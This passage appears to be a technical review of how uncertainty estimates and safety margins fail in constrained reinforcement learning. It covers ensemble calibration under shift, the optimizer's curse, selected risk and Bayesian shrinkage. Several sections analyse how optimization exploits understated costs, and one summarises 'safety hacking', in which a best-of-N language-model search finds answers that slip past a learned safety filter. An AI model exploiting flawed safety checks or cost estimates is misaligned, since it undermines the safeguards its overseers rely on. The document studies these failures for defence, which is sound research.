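*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) compares nine approximation and averaging methods on sleep recordings, and calls it unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging systematically improves reliability under shift. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), rates variational networks below ensembles under shift because variational networks concentrate on one family of explanations, while ensembles can cover several.

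### Calibration on altered images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods on data that differed more and more from the training set. They tested classifiers, which are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions they make with 80% confidence are right. Calibration often got worse as the data became less like the training set, and deep ensembles were among the better methods.

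*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a standard set of small photographs. A deep ensemble's calibration error was 0.007 on ordinary test images and 0.206 on severely corrupted ones, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 58%. Its near-perfect calibration on ordinary images therefore gave little indication of its calibration on the corrupted ones. The ensemble still had the best calibration of the methods compared.

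Ensembles can also be underconfident. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño climate forecasts, found that averaging the networks made the ensemble underconfident, mostly in short-range forecasts. A single correction factor fixed most of this. But if networks are underconfident in familiar states and overconfident in unfamiliar ones, one factor cannot correct both.

### Imagined runs that return to familiar states

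Image corruption affects a single prediction, whereas a control agent feeds its predictions back into the model for many steps. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) tests whether ensemble disagreement still tracks prediction error over such runs. It studies the recurrent state space model, the kind of model that the widely used Dreamer agents plan with. This model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

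Berger and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and running or hopping with three different bodies. They trained on each task five times, for one million steps per run. They also trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used the disagreement among these networks as the measure of uncertainty. To measure the true error, they decoded the latent states into body positions, replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions.

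For each training run, the experiment used the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and the model imagined ten runs of 50 steps from each. Position error kept growing from both kinds of start, but disagreement stayed low and flat from the low-disagreement starts and quickly fell to the same low level from the high-disagreement starts. The paper plots these curves without giving a correlation coefficient. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, so most of the growing error came from imagining many steps in a row.

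Berger and colleagues attribute the falling disagreement to an attractor effect, in which imagined runs drift toward latent states that were common in training. For example, if a running robot is about to fall, the model may predict that it recovers and continues its normal stride. All five networks have learned how a normal stride continues, so they agree even if the real robot falls. Disagreement about the next step measures how well the networks have learned what follows the imagined state, not whether the robot could have reached that state.

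Over 1,000 random starts per training run, the imagined runs also predicted systematically higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. Berger and colleagues suggest that the agent tends to perform well in the familiar states. If those states are also safer than the real ones, the imagined runs would understate cost too, though the experiments did not measure costs. The image-based version of CAP bases its penalty on disagreement about the next latent state, so that penalty could shrink in the same way.

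Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, which complicates the result. Disagreement had to begin high, and some decline was likely because extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. The choice also excluded unfamiliar states in which the networks agreed and were wrong. The low-disagreement starts give stronger evidence, because the error there grew for 50 steps with no visible change in the ensemble's disagreement.

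### Ensembles that predict measured states

*Biased Dreams* tested only latent models on its four tasks. For comparison, Berger and colleagues plotted predictions from an ensemble that predicts the HalfCheetah robot's joint angles and speeds directly. From an unfamiliar start, the predictions became unstable, and both the error and the ensemble's disagreement were high. This behaviour is more useful for a safety margin, but the evidence is a single example, and Berger and colleagues describe their analysis of the attractor effect as qualitative.

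Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case for ensembles of this kind in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, which shares two authors with *Biased Dreams*. In a small example, they map the training data, the model's true error and the ensemble's uncertainty over the whole state space. The error and the uncertainty are both low near the data and high elsewhere. Their method therefore uses the model only where uncertainty is below a threshold, and stops a simulated run when it leaves this region or accumulates too much uncertainty.

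A small one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller. A related method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a filter that changes an agent's action when it could lead to a failure or into an uncertain region. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that limit the average cost, but state that it has no rigorous guarantee.

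These results measure driving performance and failures, so they do not show that the uncertainty estimates were calibrated. The method also assumes that the ensemble is an unbiased estimate of the true dynamics inside the trusted region. This assumption excludes lasting errors shared by the ensemble's members. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the thresholds that define the region using heuristics based on the current model's training data.

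Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured coverage on a state-based ensemble for a four-legged robot. At 100 steps, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90, so the spread ranked predictions by reliability very well. However, the truth lay within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution. If the errors were normally distributed, the spread would have to be about 17 times larger to reach 68%.

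Much of the shortfall arose because the program averages the five networks' predictions at every step of a simulated run and gives all five networks that average as the next starting point. Suppose the robot moves 2 centimetres per step, but the networks predict 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. After 100 steps the average prediction is 80 centimetres short, but the spread is still 0.14 centimetres because the networks started each step from the same place. If each network had continued from its own predictions, the spread would be 14 centimetres. When Singh made this change on the real data, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

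The rest of the shortfall has other causes. The error was larger than the spread implied even after one step, and the five predictors share most of their layers, which limits how much they can disagree. The test used recorded data from one robot with one gait, and some of that data may have been in the model's training set, so miscalibration can occur even without a new environment.

Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to prediction error. Lu and colleagues tested how well ensemble penalties detect the largest 5% of prediction errors in simulated runs and the 5% of inputs farthest from the training data. The AUC, which is the chance that a penalty ranks a random case from the target 5% above a random case from the rest, was 0.91 for large errors and 0.83 for distant inputs. Some distant inputs had accurate predictions, and some large errors occurred close to the data.

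### A robot with calibrated uncertainty under shift

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, report much better calibration on a real robot arm that learns to plug in a USB connector. Their safety critic predicts the discounted risk of a future violation. Instead of comparing several networks, it uses evidential learning, in which the critic outputs a predicted risk together with numbers that express how much evidence supports it. The uncertainty is

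β / ( ν (α − 1) ),

where ν is the strength of the evidence and α and β describe the noise. With β = 1 and α = 2, increasing ν from 1 to 10 lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.1. If the predicted risk or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over.

For the shifted tests, Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and changed the cables and the scene around the socket. The table compares their critic with an ensemble of five critics.

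| Measure | Ensemble, familiar | Ensemble, shifted | SEVI, familiar | SEVI, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

SEVI stayed close to calibrated under this shift. The ensemble ranked cases almost as well as SEVI but had a large calibration error. That error was even larger in familiar conditions, so the shift did not cause it.

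SEVI was well calibrated but still missed some failures. Under the shift, it flagged 57% of unsafe runs, compared with 43% for the ensemble, and wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones. During three-hour training sessions, the full method averaged 15 unsafe events, compared with 32 for a version that ignored uncertainty. Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee.

Kahn and colleagues' objection to predicted variance also applies to evidential learning, because nothing forces the evidence to be low away from the training data. In one region where the robot tends to get stuck, uncertainty fell as Shithil and Liu increased the training set from 20 runs to 200. This supports the estimate in that region but does not guarantee that evidence will be low in other unfamiliar regions.

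### How closely the tests resemble a policy's own states

A policy moves toward states where the model predicts high reward and low cost, so the states it visits depend on the model's predictions. Blurring an image, in contrast, does not depend on the network's prediction for it. The tests differ in how much of this dependence they reproduce.

| Test | What changed after training | Source of the change | What the test compared |
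|---|---|---|---|
| *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* | Severe image corruption | Researchers | Confidence and accuracy |
| Singh | Longer forecasts of recorded walking | Forecast length | Spread and state error |
| Shithil and Liu | Objects, cables and layout | Researchers | Confidence and safe or unsafe outcomes |
| Lu and colleagues, transfer test | Data from other policies | Policies not trained in the model | Ranking of state errors |
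| Berger and colleagues | Imagined runs of the trained policy | A policy trained in the model | Disagreement and position error |
| Lu and colleagues, exploitation test | Runs whose return the model overestimated most | Policies trained in the model without a penalty | Ranking of state errors |

The exploitation test comes closest to the conditions under which a safety margin must hold, and the penalties ranked errors on HalfCheetah less well there than in the transfer test. But even the policies in that test were trained without a penalty, so they could not learn to avoid or exploit one. None of the tests measured how often a margin covers the true cost of a policy trained against that margin.

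SEVI's training sessions used thresholds fixed in advance and a policy that changed as it learned. The sessions provide evidence about unsafe events in states the policy itself produced, but the calibration figures come from separate tests.

### Ranking errors and sizing a margin

An uncertainty estimate that ranks states well by risk is enough for some purposes, such as deciding when to stop a simulation or call a recovery policy, as long as the threshold is well placed. A safety margin requires more than good ranking, because it has to be large enough in units of cost.

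Better ranking does not guarantee better calibration. *ODP-Bench* (2025) examines methods that predict a classifier's accuracy on new data from how often models agree. The rank correlation with true accuracy was higher on one data set (0.979) than on another (0.926), but calibration was much worse on the first.

Ranking is also less helpful for the rare, large errors that matter most to safety. In Lu and colleagues' exploitation test, the ensemble's standard deviation detected the worst 1% of errors with an AUC of 0.93. Its average precision was only 0.25, so roughly one alarm in four was correct, averaged over alarm thresholds. The signal is informative, since random alarms would be correct 1% of the time, but an agent that stopped at every alarm would often stop unnecessarily.

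The right multiplier also varies between data sets. Lu and colleagues searched for the penalty weight that gave the highest reward on each of twelve data sets. Where the search chose the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty, the best weight ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. For the Hopper robot alone, it was 4.46 with data from a random policy and 37.28 with data from a moderately good one. The search also tuned other settings and aimed for reward instead of safety, so these numbers do not measure the margin's error directly. They do show that a weight tuned on one data set may suit another poorly, even for the same robot.

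Even if the estimated state error is the right size, it still has to be converted into a cost error. A position error of 2 centimetres can change the number of collisions from zero to one if a robot passes 1 centimetre from an obstacle, whereas an error of 20 centimetres in an empty room has no effect on that number. SBSRL and LAMBDA simulate the policy separately in each network, which gives a spread in units of cost, but this spread leaves out any error the networks share.

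One remedy for a miscalibrated spread is to measure the ratio of error to spread on held-out data and rescale the spread to match. Singh did this separately for each forecast length, fitting the scaling factor on nine episodes and testing it on the tenth. For the released model, this restored coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, so it failed for the larger, rarer errors that margins are usually meant to cover.

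Rescaling can also worsen calibration on unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections improved the calibration of image classifiers on familiar data and under mild corruption, but could make it worse than no correction under severe shift. Conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out errors, also loses its standard guarantee when new inputs are not exchangeable with the held-out ones.

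## Why choosing a policy can undo its safety margin

Even a margin calibrated on average can be too small for the policy the optimizer picks. Decision analysts described a simpler version of this problem, without a cost limit, in 2006.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

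Suppose three policies all have a true reward of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that policy expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average overestimate grows to 1.54 with ten policies and about 3.24 with a thousand. Arbuzov (2026) explains in *Decision System Engineering* that when the options are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error.

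Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the examples with three and ten options and gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero because which option is B doesn't depend on the estimates, so A's overestimate averages at least zero. The proof works for any distribution of errors, as long as each estimate is right on average.

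The curse is weaker when the options' true rewards are further apart. If the three true rewards are −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best policy 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler corrected it in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007). With gaps of 3 between the rewards, the average disappointment falls to 0.07. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the same pattern in randomized experiments: the bias is largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties.

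*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that overestimating a reward is a problem with the estimate and not necessarily with the choice. If three policies are equally good, for example, the agent loses nothing by picking the one it overestimates. Under a cost limit, however, the same kind of error can make the agent run a policy that it should have rejected.

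### Adding a cost limit

An agent with a cost limit discards every policy whose predicted cost plus safety margin is above the limit, then picks the remaining policy with the highest predicted reward. Overestimating a policy's cost may exclude a safe policy, which only lowers the reward, but underestimating it may admit an unsafe one. The cost check therefore removes many of the overestimates and keeps the dangerous underestimates. The more policies the agent checks, the more likely it is to admit an unsafe one.

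Whether the agent then runs an unsafe policy depends on the reward. In many tasks, riskier policies earn more. For example, a delivery robot arrives sooner if it cuts across an icy yard. In such tasks, the best safe policies are close to the safety limit, and the unsafe ones beyond it earn even more. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how often an optimizer returns a decision on the limit in engineering problems where a learned model replaces the true constraint. In two of their test problems, the returned decision was on the learned limit in 64% and 70% of cases. In the remaining cases it was inside the limit, where a small enough error does no harm.

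Thind and colleagues define selected risk as the probability that the returned decision violates the true constraint. They prove that a margin's coverage on random inputs does not bound this risk. Their construction can be illustrated with a robot that chooses its speed v and the amount of ice u on its route, both between 0 and 1. The true cost is u + v and the limit is 1, but the model ignores the ice and predicts a cost of v. If u is equally likely to take any value, a margin of 0.9 covers the error for 90% of random choices. With this margin, the robot accepts any plan with a speed of at most 0.1, however much ice is on the route.

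If the reward favours speed and icy shortcuts, the robot chooses v = 0.1 and u = 1, which has a true cost of 1.1. If the reward favours speed and dry routes, it chooses v = 0.1 and u = 0, which has a true cost of 0.1. The selected risk is 100% for the first reward and 0% for the second, although the model and margin are the same. Raising the margin to 0.99 covers 99% of random choices, but under the first reward, the robot still exceeds the limit, with a true cost of 1.01. Even without random noise, a reward that favours plans whose cost the model understates is enough to cause this failure.

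Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a similar failure in language models. The system samples N answers, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects and returns the remaining answer with the highest predicted reward. If 1% of sampled answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. This can happen even when the filter's average error is tiny, because a large enough search finds the rare exceptions. The theory also applies to an agent that samples complete trajectories independently from a fixed policy and picks the best one, but not to a search that builds a plan step by step.

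The outcome of a very large search generally depends on how often extreme scores occur. Wachi and colleagues prove that unsafe answers dominate the selection as N grows if extreme rewards are sufficiently more common among the unsafe answers that pass than among the safe ones that pass. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a case in which optimization remains useful because extreme values of the true objective are more common than extreme errors.

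### A thousand unsafe candidates

This kind of failure can happen even when the margin is the right size for each policy. Suppose an agent has a thousand candidate policies whose true costs all exceed the limit by 1. The errors in the predicted costs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent uses the correct standard deviation and sets κ to 1.645, so the padded cost is at least the true cost for 95% of policies.

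For a candidate to pass, its cost must be understated by at least 1 + 1.645 = 2.645. The probability of that is 0.0041, so any particular unsafe policy is very unlikely to pass. But the chance that at least one of the thousand passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0041)^1000 ≈ 98%.

On average, about four unsafe policies pass. If they all earn more than every safe policy, the agent runs one of them, and the selected risk is 98% even though the margin has exactly the intended coverage for each policy.

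The result depends strongly on how far the candidates exceed the limit. If they exceed it by 2 instead of 1, the chance that at least one passes drops to 13%. Candidates only slightly over the limit pass about 5% of the time, or 50 out of a thousand, but they do less harm.

This margin has only pointwise coverage. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) notes that a uniform guarantee bounds the probability of the optimizer's curse, but a pointwise one does not.

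### When the margin is also an estimate

In deep reinforcement learning, the agent must also estimate the standard deviation of its errors. Suppose it does this for each candidate policy from five draws, independently of the error in the predicted cost. These estimates average 0.94, close to the true value of 1, but they vary between candidates. The padded cost now contains two errors, so a policy can pass because either its predicted cost or its estimated standard deviation is too low.

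| Thousand candidates, κ = 1.645 | Spread known | Spread estimated from five draws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one candidate passes, 1 over the limit | 0.41% | 1.21% |
| Average cost error of those that pass | −2.96 | −2.35 |
| Average spread used for those that pass | 1 | 0.59 |
| Average margin of those that pass | 1.645 | 0.97 |
| Chance that at least one passes, 2 over the limit | 13% | 54% |

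The number of unsafe policies that pass triples. Their average estimated spread is 0.59, well below the average of 0.94 over all candidates. The agent did not look for small spreads, but checking the padded cost favoured them, just as it favoured low predicted costs. This is the optimizer's curse on the margin itself. (The estimates in the table divide by four, the usual correction for five draws. The plain standard deviation used for the five critics earlier divides by five, which raises the chance of passing to about 1.6%.)

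The same thing happens whenever the errors in predicted cost and in spread are independent. A candidate is more likely to pass if either its predicted cost or its spread is too low, with the other held fixed, so policies that pass a check near the limit tend to have both understated. The effect would be weaker if the spread were large where the cost was understated, as it should be with a good uncertainty estimate. When the networks all make the same error, however, the spread is small where they understate the cost.

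Protecting against many candidates also takes a much larger margin when the spread is uncertain. To limit the chance that any of a thousand padded costs is too low to 5%, the agent can allow each one only a 0.005% chance of being too low. With a known spread, this raises κ from 1.645 to about 3.9. With a spread estimated from five draws, it raises κ from 2.1 to about 15.5, because a few candidates will have estimated spreads close to zero. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) proves bounds that grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the proof uses independent samples of each strategy's actual cost instead of an estimated standard deviation.

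Geneticists encountered the curse on the margin when they began testing thousands of genes with only a few measurements of each. The usual test divides a gene's measured effect by its estimated standard error. *Extracting quantitative genetic interaction phenotypes from matrix combinatorial RNAi* explains that some genes then pass because their variance estimate is small by chance, and that these results would not replicate. With few measurements per gene pair, ranking by effect size alone worked better than the usual test. *Comparison and evaluation of methods for generating differentially expressed gene lists* describes a common fix, which adds a constant to every standard error so that none can be close to zero.

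The genetic result suggests that a noisy uncertainty estimate can be worse than a constant margin. In the thousand-candidate example, a constant margin of 1.645 accepts a third as many unsafe policies as the noisy estimate does. But all the candidates in that example have the same true spread, so there are no differences in spread for the estimate to detect. If the true spreads differ widely, even a rough estimate may be useful. The estimate's quality can also change as an agent collects data. In *Object-Flow Machine Learning* (2026), which models laboratory experiments, an ensemble's standard deviation greatly understated its errors and became worse at ranking them as observations accumulated.

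### Policies that share their errors

The thousand candidates had independent errors, but real policies are often variations on one another. If two policies drive down the same corridor at nearly the same speed, a model that underestimates one policy's cost will probably underestimate the other's. The optimizer is then unlikely to find a new error by considering the second policy. This correlation is between policies, whereas the one discussed earlier was between the networks in an ensemble.

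Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if the errors are always the same, in which case the average bias disappears.

Correlation has a large effect on the thousand-candidate example too. The table gives the chance that at least one unsafe policy passes when the spread is known and every pair of policies has the same error correlation. The last column gives the number of independent candidates that would produce the same risk.

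| Correlation between policies' errors | At least one unsafe policy passes | Equivalent number of independent candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 32% | about 93 |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | about 11 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1 |

So the danger can be much smaller than the number of policies an agent checks suggests. However, correlation does not change the average number of unsafe policies that pass, which is 4.1 in every row. As correlation rises, it becomes less likely that any unsafe policy passes, but more of them pass when one does. At a correlation of 0.9, about 90 unsafe policies pass on average whenever any do, and at a correlation of 1 all thousand pass together. An agent that falls back on its second or third choice would then probably pick another unsafe policy.

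It is hard to estimate how many effectively independent candidates a real optimizer compares. If a policy has one adjustable setting and errors are similar only within a tenth of its range, there are roughly ten distinct errors to find. With five such settings, there are roughly 100,000. A neural policy has thousands of weights or more, although many changes to them hardly affect what the robot does. Training also adjusts the weights to raise the predicted reward while keeping the padded cost below the limit, rather than drawing candidates at random. An error in the model can guide those adjustments as easily as a real improvement can.

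### How a penalty holds the optimizer back

Besides adding a margin to a finished policy, an uncertainty penalty steers the optimizer away from uncertain regions during training, so it searches more near the data, where errors are smaller. In the thousand-candidate example, if the error spread were known to be 0.2 instead of 1, an unsafe policy would need an error of more than six standard deviations to pass, so even a million such candidates would almost certainly produce no failure.

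*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) shows this effect on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot that learns from recorded data to follow speed commands. The task has no cost limit, and the algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. With a penalty weight of 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the learned model by exploiting the model's errors. With a weight of 2 or more, it stayed in regions of low uncertainty and became too conservative. A weight of 1 gave a good balance, and the resulting policy performed well in the final evaluation.

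An uncertainty penalty is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate it uses. It steers the optimizer toward states with low estimated uncertainty, including both states that the model predicts well and states where the estimate is too low. The penalty would be enough if only the well-predicted states earned high rewards. But near a cost limit, the remaining reward may be in the states where uncertainty is underestimated.

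Even a correct spread does not completely remove the bias toward uncertain policies. Among policies that exceed the limit by 1, 0.41% of those with a spread of 1 pass at κ = 1.645, compared with 2.4% of those with a spread of 3. The second group's margin is three times as wide, but its errors are also three times as large, so an excess of 1 is smaller relative to those errors and less likely to be detected.

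Wachi and colleagues calculate how much protection an agent gets from staying close to familiar behaviour. Let w be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter. The system no longer simply returns the top scorer. Instead it shifts probability toward high-scoring answers, and a number C measures how far it does so. C is 1 if the probabilities do not change, and 2 if, for example, the system picks evenly from half of the answers that pass. The probability of returning an unsafe answer is then at most

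w + √( (C − 1) w (1 − w) ).

With w = 1% and C = 2, this is about 11%, no matter how many answers the system samples. With C = 1.1, it is about 4%. Even at C = 1, 1% of the returned answers are unsafe, because staying close to familiar behaviour does not remove the unsafe answers that the filter let through. Similarly, a robot's policy can stay near the recorded data and still violate the constraint where the model is wrong about those data.

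### Why an exact posterior is immune

In principle, a Bayesian agent can avoid the optimizer's curse however many policies it compares. Suppose that the true costs of its candidate policies are normally distributed with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1, that its predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and that the limit is 10. A policy with a predicted cost of 8.3 passes, because its padded cost at κ = 1.645 is 9.945.

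But a true cost of 8.3 would be very unusual for these policies, so a prediction that low probably contains a large error. With prior mean m, prior variance τ², error variance σ² and predicted cost y, Bayes' rule gives

posterior mean = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (y − m).

Here the posterior mean is 12 + ½ × (8.3 − 12) = 10.15, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the policy has only a 42% chance of being within the limit. An agent that requires a 95% chance would reject it and accept only policies with predicted costs below about 5.7.

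This adjustment is called shrinkage because it pulls the prediction toward the prior mean. The formula does not include the number of policies compared, so the chance is 42% whether the agent picked this policy at random or because its prediction was the lowest of a million.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, checked this by simulating groups of ten drugs. The measurement errors had four times the variance of the true effects, so the formula shrinks each measured effect to a fifth of its size. Senn picked either a random drug from each group or the one with the highest measured effect. The average true effect rose by 0.19 per unit of measured effect for the random picks and by 0.20 for the highest-measured drugs, a difference due to chance.

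Suppose the agent runs only policies that, given all its data, have at least a 95% posterior probability of meeting the limit. Its choice depends on the data, but the posterior is already conditioned on that data, so the chosen policy also has at least a 95% probability of meeting the limit. This holds for every possible data set, so it also holds on average. The argument works for any optimizer and requires no correction for the number of candidates.

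The padded cost in the thousand-candidate example is also a Bayesian rule, but its prior did not match the true costs. The prior is extremely wide, so τ²/(τ² + σ²) is close to 1 and the posterior is a bell curve around the prediction. Requiring a 95% probability that the cost is within the limit then means adding 1.645 standard deviations to the predicted cost. The rule failed because this prior treats a wide range of costs as about equally plausible, while the true costs were all 1 above the limit. A prior that matched those costs would have led the agent to reject every candidate.

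In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explain that selection requires no adjustment if the true value and the data are drawn together each time, from the prior and the noise model, but does require adjustment if the true value stays fixed and only the data are redrawn. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) reports the same distinction. For robots, the first case describes many environments drawn from the prior, each with its own data, and the second describes one robot that could have collected different data. Bayesian inference therefore protects a fleet against selection effects on average, but one robot in the fleet may have a much higher risk than the others.

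Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage on 167 online experiments that a company had repeated. A single prior for all the experiments reduced the average error of the estimated effects by 12%, and a more flexible version reduced it by 21%. A company that runs many similar experiments can learn from them which effects are plausible, but a robot entering a new building has no comparable collection of past environments for learning a prior over dynamics.

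Policies run in the same environment have related costs, so the prior must be right about how those costs are related as well as about each policy on its own. Senn gives an example in which one drug has a measured effect of 3 and the others average 1. If the drugs are unrelated under the prior, the estimate for the first drug is 2. If there are a hundred drugs and they are all equally strong under the prior, the estimate is about 1.0. Both priors give each drug's effect the same distribution, so checking them one drug at a time could not show which is right.

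A neural network would therefore be immune only if its prior gave realistic probabilities to whole environments, its noise model were correct and its posterior were accurate for the cost of every policy the optimizer might consider. The common priors and fast approximations described earlier do not meet these requirements. Accuracy for most policies would not be enough, because the optimizer can select the policies for which the approximation is wrong.

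Even with an exact posterior, choosing among many policies can undo the safety margin if the agent represents the posterior with only a few samples. Suppose a thousand risky policies each violate the limit in half of the plausible environments, with different policies failing in different environments. The agent draws five environments from the posterior and accepts a policy if it is safe in all five. Each policy passes with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3%, so on average about 31 of the thousand pass. Each of these still has a 50% chance of violating the limit in the real environment.

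## Do learned policies exploit understated costs?

In a simulator, researchers can check whether a critic understates a trained policy's cost by running the policy many times and comparing the average cost with the critic's prediction. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent with no safety margin and found that its critic severely understated the cost. Similarly, Berger and colleagues found that imagined runs in latent models overstate reward. Several experiments show that adding a margin reduces the understatement of cost, but the margin may still be too small for the policies that training selects, and hardly any experiments measure whether it is large enough.

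### Minimizing a noisy cost estimate

The agent without a margin, SAC-Lag, combines a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight that turns the cost limit into a penalty. Training changes the policy to maximize

Q_r(s, a) − λ ( Q_c(s, a) − d ),

where Q_r and Q_c are the predicted total reward and cost. The program raises λ when the predicted cost is above d and lowers it when the predicted cost is below.

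When λ is above 0, training favours actions with low predicted costs, including actions whose costs the critic understates. The predicted cost of the favoured action therefore tends to be too low, even if the critic's errors average zero, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

The error can then grow, because the critic learns from its own estimate for the next step. In the extreme case where the policy finds a new understatement of 0.5 at every step, the total would approach 50 at γ = 0.99. An understated cost makes an unsafe action look acceptable. It also lowers λ, which weakens the penalty for all actions.

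Wu and colleagues measured the bias by running the current policy for 100 test episodes at intervals during training and averaging the discounted costs. On both example tasks, SAC-Lag's predictions were far below these averages and its policies satisfied the constraint poorly. SAC-Lag reuses data from older policies, which reduces the new experience it needs but adds error when the current policy visits different states. Gao, Ding and colleagues report in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that CPO and PID Lagrangian, which train on fresh data, also consistently understated costs, so reusing old data is not the only cause. Each of their comparisons used 1,000 test episodes.

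Whether the critics overestimate or underestimate cost depends on λ. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found this in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* (2024), where they fixed λ at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on the Hopper robot with a speed limit. The result fits the explanation above, because at λ = 0 the policy ignores cost, so training does not push it toward actions with low cost estimates.

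Zhang and colleagues also describe an error unrelated to uncertainty. The limit d applies to a whole episode, but many algorithms compare it with the critic's average prediction over all stored states, including those near the end. In an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps that cost 0.02 each, the total cost is 20, but the remaining cost averages about 10. With a limit of 15, the policy would pass even if every critic were exactly right, so a margin based on disagreement would not help. Their fix uses only starting states. When they removed it, the agent was far too cautious on one task and far over the limit on another.

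### The mean plus k standard deviations

Wu and colleagues replaced the single critic with an ensemble and padded its mean prediction with k standard deviations, so k has the same role as κ. The critics have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their starting weights. Each learns from its own estimate for the next step, rather than from a shared target like that of Hou and colleagues, so an error in one critic's target does not pass directly to the others. However, one policy picks the next action for all of them, and training has pushed that policy toward actions with low padded cost.

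With k = 2, Wu and colleagues found that the padded cost was an approximate upper bound on the measured cost. Their final algorithm, CAL, uses only k = 0.5 on most tasks and 0.8 on one. It adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the padded cost and the limit. This penalty reduces swings in the policy near the limit. The agent then collects most of its data in a small region, where the critics' estimates converge and the margin shrinks. On the two example tasks, the smaller k with the second penalty led to fewer violations than a much larger k without it.

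The clearest evidence that the margin helps comes from changing k while keeping everything else fixed. At k = 0, violations rose significantly, and on two Safety Gym tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1, the agent never settled on a policy within the limit. Larger values generally lowered the cost, but values that were too large also reduced the reward. Over six random seeds per task, CAL reached about the same reward as methods that train only on fresh data, with far fewer samples and violations.

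Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a bidding policy had to give each advertiser a promised return on spending. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL missed the promised return in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and collected more than twice as much in payments as the best of them. The paper calls the padded cost an "upper confidence bound", a term that might lead a reader to expect a much lower miss rate.

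### How much k would cover

The name suggests a high probability of coverage, and under ideal conditions that probability is easy to calculate. Suppose five critics' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the true cost behaves like a sixth draw. The padded cost is then at least as high as the true cost with probability

P( T ≤ k √(4/6) ),

where T follows Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which allows for the error in estimating a spread from five numbers. At k = 0.5 the probability is about 65%, at k = 2 it is about 91%, and reaching 95% takes a k of about 2.6. CAL actually uses four critics on the running robots and six on Safety Gym, which changes the figure for k = 0.5 by at most about one percentage point.

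The result depends much more on how strongly the critics' errors are correlated. In the table, the five critics' errors are normally distributed with mean zero. When their correlation is 0.5, coverage is the same as if the true cost were a sixth draw alongside the critics' five estimates.

| Correlation between critics' errors | Coverage at k = 0.5 | Coverage at k = 2 | k needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
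| 0 | 81% | 99% | 1.1 |
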